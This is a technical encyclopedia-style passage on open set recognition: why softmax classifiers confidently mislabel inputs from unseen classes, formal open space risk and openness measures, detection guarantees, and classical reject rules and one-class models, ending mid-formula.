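# Open Set Recognition: Detecting Inputs from Classes Never Seen in Training

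## What a classifier does with a class it was never taught

Open set recognition is the machine learning task of classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training. Most research on it concerns images. An ordinary, or closed-set, classifier cannot reject inputs from unknown classes because it assigns every input to one of its training classes.

Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, describe a neural network trained to classify clothing. When given a picture of an owl, it labeled the picture "t-shirt" with very high confidence. Its possible outputs included "t-shirt" but not "owl" or "none of these", so the network was not faulty in the usual sense.

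Hassen (2018) notes in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* that new malware families emerge regularly. A closed-set malware classifier assigns each new family to one it was trained on. A face recognition system has the same problem with people who never enrolled, because it must determine whether a face is in its gallery before naming it.

### Features, logits and softmax

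In a neural network classifier, a series of layers turns the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a vector of numbers called features. The space of all such vectors is the feature space. A final layer then computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class, usually as a weighted sum of the features with a separate set of weights for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits are equal and larger than all the others.

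Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so most networks pass them through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the softmax score of the first class is

exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People often read these scores as probabilities and call the largest one the network's confidence.

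The softmax formula explains the owl's label. The scores sum to one over the known classes alone, which leaves no probability for anything else. Softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes" (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018, *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*). It also discards the overall size of the logits, which might have helped. Subtracting 10 from each of the three logits above gives −8, −9 and −10 but leaves the softmax scores unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. An input with low logits for every class can therefore receive the same confidence as one with a high logit for its own class.

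An unfamiliar input sometimes produces nearly equal logits, and so low confidence, but nothing in ordinary training requires this. For inputs far from the training data, there are good reasons to expect high confidence instead.

### Zooming out

*Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) zooms out from a plot of a simple classifier. This nearest-class-mean classifier computes the average position of each class's training examples and gives a new point the label of the closest average. Close up, the plot looks sensible, with boundaries running between a few clusters. From further away, the clusters shrink to specks, but the boundaries continue to the edge of the plot and every point still has a label. The space far from all training examples is called open space, and open space risk measures how much of it a classifier labels as a known class.

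A classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from all its training examples. For example, a one-dimensional classifier might have class means at −1 and +1 and compute softmax scores from the negative squared distances to the two means. A point exactly on the second mean gets a confidence of 0.98 for that class. A point at 3, outside both clusters if they are tight, gets 0.99999, and at 1,000 the confidence is indistinguishable from 1. That last point is 999 units from one mean and 1,001 from the other, which is a small relative difference, but softmax depends on the difference between the squared distances, which is 4,000.

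*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks becomes almost certain of one class when an input is scaled up far enough. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a steady rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the softmax score of that class tends to 1. The theorem covers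 almost every direction from the origin, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

The proof assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the construction in practice by scaling up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. After the researchers forced these values back into range, both networks still classified more than 98% of the images with confidence above 95%.

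Only some architectures are overconfident on inputs far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. The bumps shrink with distance, so all the logits approach zero and the softmax scores become nearly equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a comparable guarantee for ReLU networks by adding an extra class whose score dominates the original ones far from the data. Taking the largest score from a radial basis function network still gives a known label, but the low confidence serves as a warning. Neither guarantee helps much when an unknown class has features close to those of a known one, which can happen with an owl if the features only record what separates one garment from another.

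### Known classes, known unknowns and unknown classes

Dhamija and colleagues sort inputs by what was available in training. Known classes are those the system should recognise, and it has labelled examples of them. The system should reject everything else, which includes both known unknowns and unknown classes. Known unknowns are training examples that belong to none of the classes of interest and are used as background or negative data. Unknown classes, also called unknown unknowns, have no training examples and appear only at test time or in use.

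In one experiment, the ten digits were the known classes, handwritten Latin letters were the known unknowns, and characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, were the unknown classes. A network trained only on the digits gave most of the Devanagari characters a high softmax score for some digit. Adding the letters to training as a background class moved most of the Devanagari characters into the background region, but many still overlapped with the digits. Letters are a small sample of the unlimited range of things that are not digits, and how well this training works on unknown classes depends on how much they resemble that sample.

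Mundt and colleagues use the same three names slightly differently in their 2020 paper. They describe known unknowns partly by the model's behaviour, as inputs it cannot predict confidently, and unknown unknowns as inputs for which its predictions are generally overconfident and false. Dividing inputs by training data is safer because it fixes an input's category before any model runs. Under the behavioural description, retraining the network could change the same owl's category.

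### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Open set recognition has close neighbours, and authors often use the names interchangeably.

- Open set recognition requires a system to name the class of each input from a known class and to reject inputs from unknown classes.
- Out-of-distribution detection requires it to detect inputs that differ from the training distribution in any way, including image style as well as class.
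- Novelty or anomaly detection requires it to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones, with no need to say which known class a normal input belongs to.
- Classification with a reject option allows it to abstain whenever its prediction is likely to be wrong, even if the input belongs to a known class.

The boundary between open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection is the least settled. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish semantic shift, a change in which classes appear, from covariate shift, a change in how the same classes look. They say out-of-distribution detection for classifiers usually targets semantic shift, which makes it the same problem as open set recognition, though out-of-distribution detection also covers a broader range of tasks. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,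 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say the practical difference is in how methods are tested. Researchers in open set recognition typically take a dataset with N classes, train on K of them and use the remaining N − K as unknowns. Those in out-of-distribution detection typically train on all the classes and take the unknowns from a second dataset. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) also places the main difference in the benchmark setup, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes open set recognition as dealing with new classes within the same domain.

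A picture from a second dataset may differ from the training images in framing, resolution or background as well as in class, and a detector can reject it for any of those reasons. When the unseen class is one type of garment held out from a clothing dataset, those other differences are absent. Good results on a second dataset are therefore weak evidence that a detector can reject a held-out class.

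Novelty and anomaly detection differ mainly in purpose. An assembly-line inspector treats an anomaly as a defect, whereas in novelty detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, new inputs are material for later learning. With several training classes, novelty detection poses the same detection problem as open set recognition but doesn't require classifying the known inputs. Mundt and colleagues distinguish open set recognition from novelty detection and reject options because researchers typically still evaluate the latter two in a closed world. That distinction rests on evaluation practice, and it is hard to reconcile with definitions under which novelty detection is exactly the detection of new categories.

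Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two kinds of rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap there, as with a shoe halfway between a sneaker and an ankle boot. More training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the input, such as an owl, is too dissimilar to anything in the training set. A system that rejects inputs based only on confidence cannot separate the two cases, and may reject the shoe but accept the owl.

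### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors compute a single number for each input, called a detection score, and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax value. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) accepts a prediction if this value is high enough and otherwise outputs a reject label. A detector can err by rejecting an input from a known class or by accepting one from an unknown class.

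Suppose five known inputs receive scores of 0.99, 0.96, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four unknown inputs receive 0.97, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40. The threshold determines how many known inputs the classifier wrongly rejects and how many unknown inputs it wrongly accepts.

| Threshold | Known inputs rejected | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
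| 0.98 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold removes both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted at every threshold. They then measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a known and an unknown input, and the known input has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.65.

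A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold someone wants to use. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The network misclassified 8.87% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on the test images and 0.800 on the house numbers, and the AUROC was 0.850. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

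Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, trained a standard network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and it classified 93.36% of the test images correctly. As a score they used entropy, which is low when softmax puts nearly all its weight on one class and high when the weight is spread out. A threshold that kept 95% of the known data rejected only 38.36% of handwritten digits and 23.75% of CIFAR-10 images. The same design trained on digits rejected far more, 88.04% of the clothing images and 91.06% of CIFAR-10. A score's performance evidently depends heavily on which classes are known and which are not, so a figure from one pair of datasets is a poor guide to another.

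AUROC also ignores whether an accepted known input received the right label. OSCR measures this by plotting correct classifications against wrongly accepted unknowns. AUROC also doesn't show developers how to choose the threshold, which they must do without any examples of the unknown classes. Hassen treats a small share of the training data, say 1%, as outliers and sets the threshold to exclude them. This determines roughly how many known inputs the system will reject, provided that later data resemble the training set, but not how many unknown inputs it will accept.

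## The formal definition of open set recognition and what can be proved from it

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues defined open set recognition as an optimisation problem. They knew of no earlier formal definition, only of testing protocols, such as those for face recognition systems that have to reject strangers.

The formal definition covers one class of interest at a time, for example "dog". The training data contain dogs, along with frogs and birds as negative examples. For a system that only needs to recognise dogs, the frogs and birds are known unknowns. The test data add classes that appear nowhere in training, such as raccoons. The task is to find a function f that accepts dogs and rejects everything else.

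### Ideal, empirical and open space risk

A loss function L(x, y, f(x)) sets the penalty for giving input x the label f(x) when its true class is y. A correct label costs nothing. The ideal risk of a classifier is its average penalty over everything it could ever meet:

R_I(f) = ∫ L(x, y, f(x)) P(x, y),

where P is the joint probability distribution of inputs and classes. Nobody knows P, so nobody can minimise the ideal risk directly. The usual substitute is the empirical risk R_E, a measure of the errors on the training data. But open space contains no training examples, so a classifier can claim all of it without adding to its empirical risk.

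Scheirer and colleagues therefore add a term for open space. They enclose the positive training examples and the surrounding open space O in a large ball S, and let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts an input and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

The numerator is the volume of open space that the classifier accepts, and the denominator is the total volume it accepts.

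Suppose inputs are single numbers between −10 and 10 and the known data fill the interval [0, 2]. A rule that accepts every x above 0 accepts a length of 10, of which 8 is open space, so its risk is 8/10 = 0.8. A rule that accepts only [0, 2.5] has a risk of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Both rules accept all the known data, so errors on those data cannot distinguish them.

Open set recognition is then the search, within a set H of allowed functions, for the f that minimises

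R_O(f) + λR_E(f),

where the constant λ sets the weight of training errors. If the only allowed rules were [0, 2.5] and [0, 1.9], and the known data were spread evenly, the first would total 0.2. The second would total 0.05λ, because it avoids open space but rejects 5% of the known data. The tighter rule wins if λ is below 4. Scheirer and colleagues used λ = 1 in their experiments. They also allow hard limits on training errors, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances for a face verification system.

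The definition does not specify how far from a training example open space begins, or which functions belong to H. If H includes every function, a trivial solution is to choose a distance, count everything beyond it as open space, and accept only inputs within that distance of a positive training example. The open space risk is then zero, and so is the empirical risk if no negative example lies in the accepted region. Whether this rule recognises new dogs depends on the chosen distance.

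### The appeal to the Principle of Indifference

Scheirer and colleagues appeal to the Principle of Indifference to justify measuring risk by volume. Under this principle, alternatives should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Nothing favours one label over another far from the training data, so they treat all labels there, known and unknown, as equally likely. If there are many possible unknown classes, any particular known label is then almost certainly wrong.

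A constant probability density cannot extend over an infinite space, because its total would not be one, so the definition needs the ball S. Inside S, Scheirer and colleagues take probability to be proportional to volume. They present the formula as only one theoretical possibility. More precise versions would need assumptions about how common the unknown classes are and where they lie, which the training data cannot supply.

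A familiar objection to the principle, known as Bertrand's paradox, is that the answer depends on the choice of variable. If we record the cube of x instead of x in the example above, the known data fill [0, 8] and the rule [0, 2.5] becomes [0, 15.625]. The rule accepts the same inputs, but its open space risk rises from 0.2 to 7.625/15.625, or about 0.49. The choice of variable matters for neural networks because training shapes the feature space, so two networks could accept the same photographs and still have different open space risks.

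### The size of the universe and the 2019 revision

The 2013 formula also depends on the size of the ball. Widening the universe in the example to [−1000, 1000] raises the risk of the rule x > 0 to 998/1000, or 0.998, and leaves the risk of [0, 2.5] at 0.2. The accepted open space can never exceed the total accepted space, so the risk is at most 1 for every classifier, however large the universe. Requiring the risk to be bounded therefore excludes no classifier.

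In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult, Cruz and colleagues changed the denominator to the region around the known data, which has a length of 2 in the example.

| Rule | Universe | 2013 risk | 2019 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | [−10, 10] | 0.8 | 4 |
| x > 0 | [−1000, 1000] | 0.998 | 499 |
| x > 0 | the whole line | tends to 1 | infinite |
| [0, 2.5] | any of these | 0.2 | 0.25 |

For rules that accept all of the known region, the two versions rank classifiers in the same order, because the 2019 risk equals r/(1 − r), where r is the 2013 risk. Only the 2019 risk can be infinite, so "bounded open space risk" now excludes some classifiers. To meet the bound, a classifier's score for a class has to decrease with distance from the training data, which is the idea behind compact abating probability models.

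Even the 2019 requirement separates classifiers only in a space of infinite volume, such as the set of all possible feature vectors. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the space of all images of a given size has finite volume. Every classifier on that space that accepts some of the region around the known data has finite risk, and so meets the requirement.

In two or more dimensions, a linear classifier accepts everything on one side of a plane. Scheirer and colleagues estimate its risk by placing the training data in a ball of radius r and treating everything between that ball and a larger one of radius R as open space. In d dimensions the risk is about 1 − (r/R)^d, which approaches 1 as R grows.

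The exponent d makes the risk hard to interpret when there are many features. Scheirer and colleagues used 3,780 features per image in some of their object recognition experiments. In that many dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10¹⁶. If the known data filled the original ball, a detector that accepted the enlarged one would seem tight, but its 2013 risk would be indistinguishable from 1. Its 2019 risk would be about 2 × 10¹⁶, which still counts as bounded.

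Scheirer and colleagues' own classifier, the 1-vs-Set machine, accepts only the slab between two parallel planes. They give this slab an open space risk of zero because its share of a ball's volume shrinks to nothing as the ball grows. But their formula compares the distant part of the slab with the slab itself, not with the whole ball. In a disc of radius 1,000, a strip of width 1 passing near the centre covers less than 0.1% of the area, but if the data lie within 10 units of the centre, about 99% of the strip is open space. In two or more dimensions, the slab's risk therefore tends to 1 under the 2013 formula and to infinity under the 2019 one as the ball grows.

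### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also introduced a measure of how many of the classes in a test were missing from training:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

The target classes are those the system has to identify. Openness is 0 when the numbers of training, target and testing classes are equal, and it approaches 1 as the number of testing classes grows, though the square root slows its rise. If the training classes are also the target classes, and the test contains K known and U unknown classes, the formula becomes 1 − 1/√(1 + U/(2K)). Only the ratio of unknown to known classes matters, so a test with 6 known and 4 unknown classes is as open as one with 600 and 400.

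The class counts below come from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which describes the standard image benchmarks. In the CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 tests, a model trains on four classes of CIFAR-10 and is tested with 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness |
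|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% |

The 2013 paper is inconsistent about what counts as a target class. In one experiment, Scheirer and colleagues took each of 88 object classes in turn as the class of interest, trained with 3 to 30 negative classes, and reported openness values from 42% to 82%. With training counts of 30 and 3, the formula gives these values only if the testing and target classes both number 88, since 1 − √(60/176) = 0.416 and 1 − √(6/176) = 0.815. Counting one target class would fit a definition built around a single class of interest, but it gives 18% and 74%. In their face verification experiments, the target classes are the 12 people in the gallery, and the formula gives the reported 24% for 30 people in testing and 52% for 94. Openness figures from different papers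 are comparable only if the papers count target classes in the same way.

A more serious objection is that openness depends on the number of classes but not on how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Vaze and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them against two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one close in meaning to the known classes and one far from them. Openness was 18.4% for both sets, but AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the close set. When they instead drew unknown classes at random and increased their number from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from 18.4% to 59.2%, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

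Adding test classes has a small effect partly because AUROC averages over pairs of known and unknown inputs, and a larger random draw from the same pool of classes has roughly the same average. In their object experiment, Scheirer and colleagues raised openness by removing classes from training, which leaves a classifier with fewer kinds of negative example to learn from. All the binary classifiers they tested got worse as a result. The same rise in openness can therefore mean either a harder learning problem or just more test classes.

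### What a bound on volume says about error rates

Open space risk is not an error rate, because the share of unknown inputs that a rule accepts depends on where those inputs fall. For example, the rule [0, 2.5] accepts every unknown input between 2 and 2.5 and none near −5. It also accepts every unknown input between 0 and 2, a region that does not count as open space.

The figures would differ even if unknown inputs were spread evenly over the universe, as the Principle of Indifference suggests. The rule would accept 12.5% of the unknown inputs in [−10, 10] and 0.125% of those in [−1000, 1000], but its open space risk under the 2013 formula would be 0.2 in both cases.

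A finite bound in an unlimited space rules out one failure, accepting an infinite volume far from the data. The theorem of Hein and colleagues on scaled-up inputs implies that ReLU networks have this failure when they accept inputs by softmax confidence. A rule that accepts an input when its largest softmax score exceeds 0.99, or any other threshold below 1, accepts the far end of almost every ray from the origin. The accepted volume is therefore infinite, and so is the open space risk in the 2019 version. Hein and colleagues add that temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax, cannot detect these inputs either.

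For radial basis function networks, they prove a bound in the other direction. The logit of class k is the sum of w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) over the training examples x_l. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes, K the number of classes, r the distance from x to the nearest training example, and ε any positive number. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every softmax score is within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.64. Beyond it, every class scores between 0.09 and 0.11. A threshold above 0.11 thus confines acceptance to within 2.64 units of some training example, and the accepted volume is finite.

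### A guaranteed detection rate

Guaranteeing an error rate requires an assumption about the unknown inputs. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) make such an assumption in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* and prove a guarantee on the share of unknown inputs that a detector catches. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error.

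Their motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects. Scientists have a clean training set containing only the known species. They can also collect an unlabelled mixed sample in which a share α of the insects belong to other species. An anomaly detector trained on the clean data gives each insect a score, with higher scores for less familiar ones. For any score t, let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of clean, mixed and unknown-species insects that score at or below t. Because the mixed sample combines known and unknown species,

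F_m = (1 − α)F₀ + αF_a, and therefore F_a = (F_m − (1 − α)F₀) / α.

If α is known, every term on the right-hand side of the second equation can be estimated without labelled examples of unknown species. The algorithm chooses the largest threshold at which the estimate of F_a is at most a chosen value q, such as 0.05, and flags every insect that scores above that threshold.

For example, let α be 0.1, and suppose that 90% of the clean insects and 82% of the mixed ones score below some threshold. Then F_a is (0.82 − 0.81)/0.1 = 0.1, so the threshold catches 90% of the unknown species. If sampling error had changed the 82% to 83%, the estimate of F_a would have doubled to 0.2, because dividing by a small α magnifies such errors.

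The theorem assumes that both samples contain n independent draws and that the scores have continuous distributions. If

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm detects at least a share 1 − q − ε of the unknown inputs. With q, ε and δ all set to 0.05, this means detecting 90% of them with 95% confidence. The formula then requires about 7,900 examples in each sample if α is 0.5, about 315,000 if α is 0.1, and about 35 million if α is 0.01.

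In practice, samples much smaller than the theorem requires can come close to the target. In one simulation with α = 0.1, 10,000 examples per sample and a target of 98%, the algorithm detected 97.5% of the unknown inputs on average. The theorem would have required about 862,000 examples to guarantee the rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached. The algorithm did badly on small samples with few unknowns, averaging 71% against the same target with 100 examples and α = 0.01.

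Users rarely know α exactly, but an upper bound α′ is enough if F₀(t) is at least as large as F_m(t) at every score t, meaning that the mixed sample tends to look at least as unfamiliar as the clean one. With α′ in place of α, the algorithm overestimates the share of unknown inputs it misses and so sets a lower threshold. This preserves the detection rate but causes more false alarms. If nothing is known about α, the only safe bound is 1. The estimate of F_a is then F_m, and the algorithm flags about 95% of all inputs when q is 0.05. In experiments on six standard datasets, overestimating α by at most 0.01 raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34.

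The guarantee holds however good or bad the anomaly detector is, but the number of false alarms depends on the detector's quality. When Liu and colleagues used the true α on these datasets, between 3.6% and 26.9% of inputs from known classes triggered an alarm.

Later unknown inputs must come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, although their share may change, so the guarantee does not cover a species that first arrives after the scientists collect their sample. Liu and colleagues also exclude adversarial settings, where someone may choose inputs to evade detection. Because unlabelled examples of the new species are available during training, these species are not unknown classes in the strict sense. Those examples allow the method to control an error rate directly.

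### Whether detection can be learned from known classes alone

Without a mixed sample, a learner sees only the known classes. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examine when such data are enough, a question Fang and others raised in 2022. In PAC theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every distribution the problem allows. Fang and colleagues find a necessary condition for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable and use it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. They note that some conditions of these theorems may not hold in practice.

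One obstacle is that the best rule for separating known from unknown inputs depends on where the unknown inputs fall, which the training data doesn't show. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2], half of all test inputs come from an unknown class, and a rule only has to decide whether each input is known or unknown. If the unknown inputs are spread evenly over [1, 2], two thirds of the inputs in that interval are unknown, so the best rule rejects the whole interval and misclassifies 25% of test inputs. If they are instead spread evenly over [5, 6], the best rule accepts only the inputs in [0, 2] and makes no errors.

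The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in. Rejecting the interval [1, 2] adds 25 percentage points of avoidable error in the second world, and accepting it adds 25 points in the first. Rejecting half of it adds 12.5 points in both. More training data cannot help, because even perfect knowledge of the known class would not distinguish the two worlds.

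Detection becomes easy under stronger assumptions. If the known inputs fill an interval that contains no unknown inputs, a learner can accept everything between the smallest and largest of its n training values. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and on average it rejects 2/(n + 1) of the known ones.

Many problems lie between these extremes. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory highly pessimistic for a task that works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which in general terms requires one sample size that suffices for every allowed case, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size can depend on the case. They characterise when each is possible and find that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability. They also give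 algorithms for the learnable cases and the sample sizes these algorithms need.

The distinction matters when, for example, known and unknown inputs occupy alternating stripes of equal width. For any width, a learner with enough known examples can find the stripes and reject inputs that fall in the gaps between them. But no single number of examples is enough for every width, because with any fixed number, sufficiently thin stripes look like one solid block. The problem is therefore learnable only in the non-uniform sense, so a user who does not know the width cannot calculate in advance how many examples to collect. The two worlds with overlapping classes remain unlearnable in both senses because no amount of known data can distinguish them.

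## Reject rules, one-class models and the 1-vs-Set machine

Classifiers that could reject an input existed decades before Scheirer and colleagues defined open set recognition in 2013. Engineers built them to handle smudged print, image searches and strangers' faces. These classifiers differ greatly in which inputs they accept far from the training data.

### Chow's reject rule

In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, which worn printing or electrical noise may corrupt. He gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and derived the decision rule with the lowest expected loss.

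Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost C_e and a rejection cost C_r. If the most likely class has probability m given the input, answering costs C_e(1 − m) on average. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

m < 1 − C_r/C_e.

If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the machine should answer only when m is at least 0.9. Chow also considered the goal of minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. This leads to the same kind of rule, because the machine is most likely to misclassify the inputs with the smallest m.

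The one-dimensional classifier with class means at −1 and +1 shows which inputs the rule rejects. Its softmax scores equal the true class probabilities if the two classes are equally common and each is normally distributed with variance ½.

| C_r/C_e | Confidence required | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −1.15 to 1.15 |

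The rule rejects only inputs in the middle, where the two known classes overlap. When the penalty for rejection is very low, it rejects even inputs at −1 and +1, the most typical members of each class, but it still accepts an input at 1,000. This is because the rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes. Under that assumption, an input at 1,000 is almost impossible, but if one occurred, it would almost certainly come from the second class.

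In 1970 Chow published a further paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The later paper shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose the machine rejects inputs whose chance of error exceeds t. If t rises slightly, the machine mislabels about a share t of the inputs it newly accepts, so a one-point fall in the rejection rate near t = 0.1 adds about 0.1 points of error. An engineer could therefore work out the error rate from unlabelled data by counting rejections. The calculation fails badly when the data include unknown classes. It treats the label for an input at 1,000 as almost certainly correct, but any label is wrong if the input belongs to an unknown class.

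Real systems only have estimates of the class probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This helps with ambiguous inputs, but no threshold below 1 would reject the input at 1,000.

A rule based on Chow's cost argument can reject distant inputs if its list of classes includes an unknown class. Suppose that 10% of inputs come from an unknown class spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000. With a required confidence of 0.9, the rule accepts only inputs whose distance from zero is between about 0.55 and 3.52. Lowering the assumed share of unknown inputs to 1% raises the upper limit only to 3.96, because the density of a normal distribution falls quickly. However, this approach requires a guess about where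 the unknown inputs lie.

### Garbage and background classes

Another way to represent the unknown is to collect examples of it. Neural network researchers have trained an extra "garbage" or "background" class on these examples, called known unknowns, since at least 1989. The system rejects an input when the extra class gets the highest score, so it needs no threshold.

However, a background class lets the classifier reject only inputs in the region that the background examples help define. If a nearest-class-mean classifier has known means at −1 and +1 and a background mean at 5, it rejects everything above 3 but still assigns every input below 0, however distant, to the first known class. Adding a second background mean at −5 would make it reject everything below −3 as well. In d dimensions, a known class's region is bounded only if at least d + 1 other means surround its own, which is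 at least 3,781 means for images described by 3,780 features.

Scheirer and colleagues describe object detectors that used the same idea on a large scale, training on a modest number of positive examples and often millions of negatives from thousands of classes. They consider this suitable when the negatives are a good sample of the inputs the detector will receive, but inaccurate when the sample is very incomplete. They also note that a single extra training example can shift the boundary a long way in open space. A boundary that turns by one degree moves about 17 units at a distance of 1,000, where there is no training data to help choose between the two positions.

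### Density thresholds

A density model estimates how densely the known data are packed around each point, and the system rejects an input x if its estimated density p(x) is below a threshold t. A common estimator, the Parzen window, places a small bump on every training example and averages the bumps.

Accepting only inputs whose density is at least t always limits the accepted region to a volume of 1/t, because the density integrates to one over the whole space. For the two normal classes above, a threshold of 0.0005 limits the accepted length to 2,000. The accepted region actually runs from −3.52 to 3.52, a length of about 7.

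This region includes the ambiguous middle that Chow's rule rejects. An input at zero, halfway between the two classes, is equally likely to belong to either, but its density is about 0.21, more than 400 times the threshold. Density thresholds and Chow's rule therefore reject different inputs, and a system could use both.

The density is hard to estimate. Narrow bumps make the model reject new members of a known class that fall between training examples, while wide bumps make it accept much of the surrounding open space. Choosing the width gets harder as the number of features grows, because a fixed number of examples covers the space more thinly.

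### The one-class support vector machine

A one-class model learns a boundary without estimating the data's density everywhere. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf et al. (2001) fit a function that is positive on a region containing most of the data and negative outside it. Their method extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Because only one class is available, they use the origin of the feature space in place of the second class.

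For m training examples x_i, the one-class SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + (1/(νm)) Σ ξ_i − ρ,

subject to w·Φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0. The function Φ maps each input into the feature space, w gives the direction of the boundary, and the machine accepts x when w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ. Minimising the first and last terms pushes the boundary away from the origin and towards the data. Each ξ_i measures how far a training example falls on the wrong side.

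The constant ν, between 0 and 1, limits how many of the m training examples the machine may exclude. Lowering ρ by a small amount δ adds δ to the objective but subtracts δ/(νm) for every excluded example. At the optimum, no change can lower the objective, so at most νm examples are excluded. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, that limit is 50.

What the machine accepts far away depends on the kernel, the function that computes the product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) for a pair of inputs. With a linear kernel, Φ leaves the input unchanged and the accepted region is everything on one side of a plane. With a Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function or RBF kernel, the score is

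Σ α_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²),

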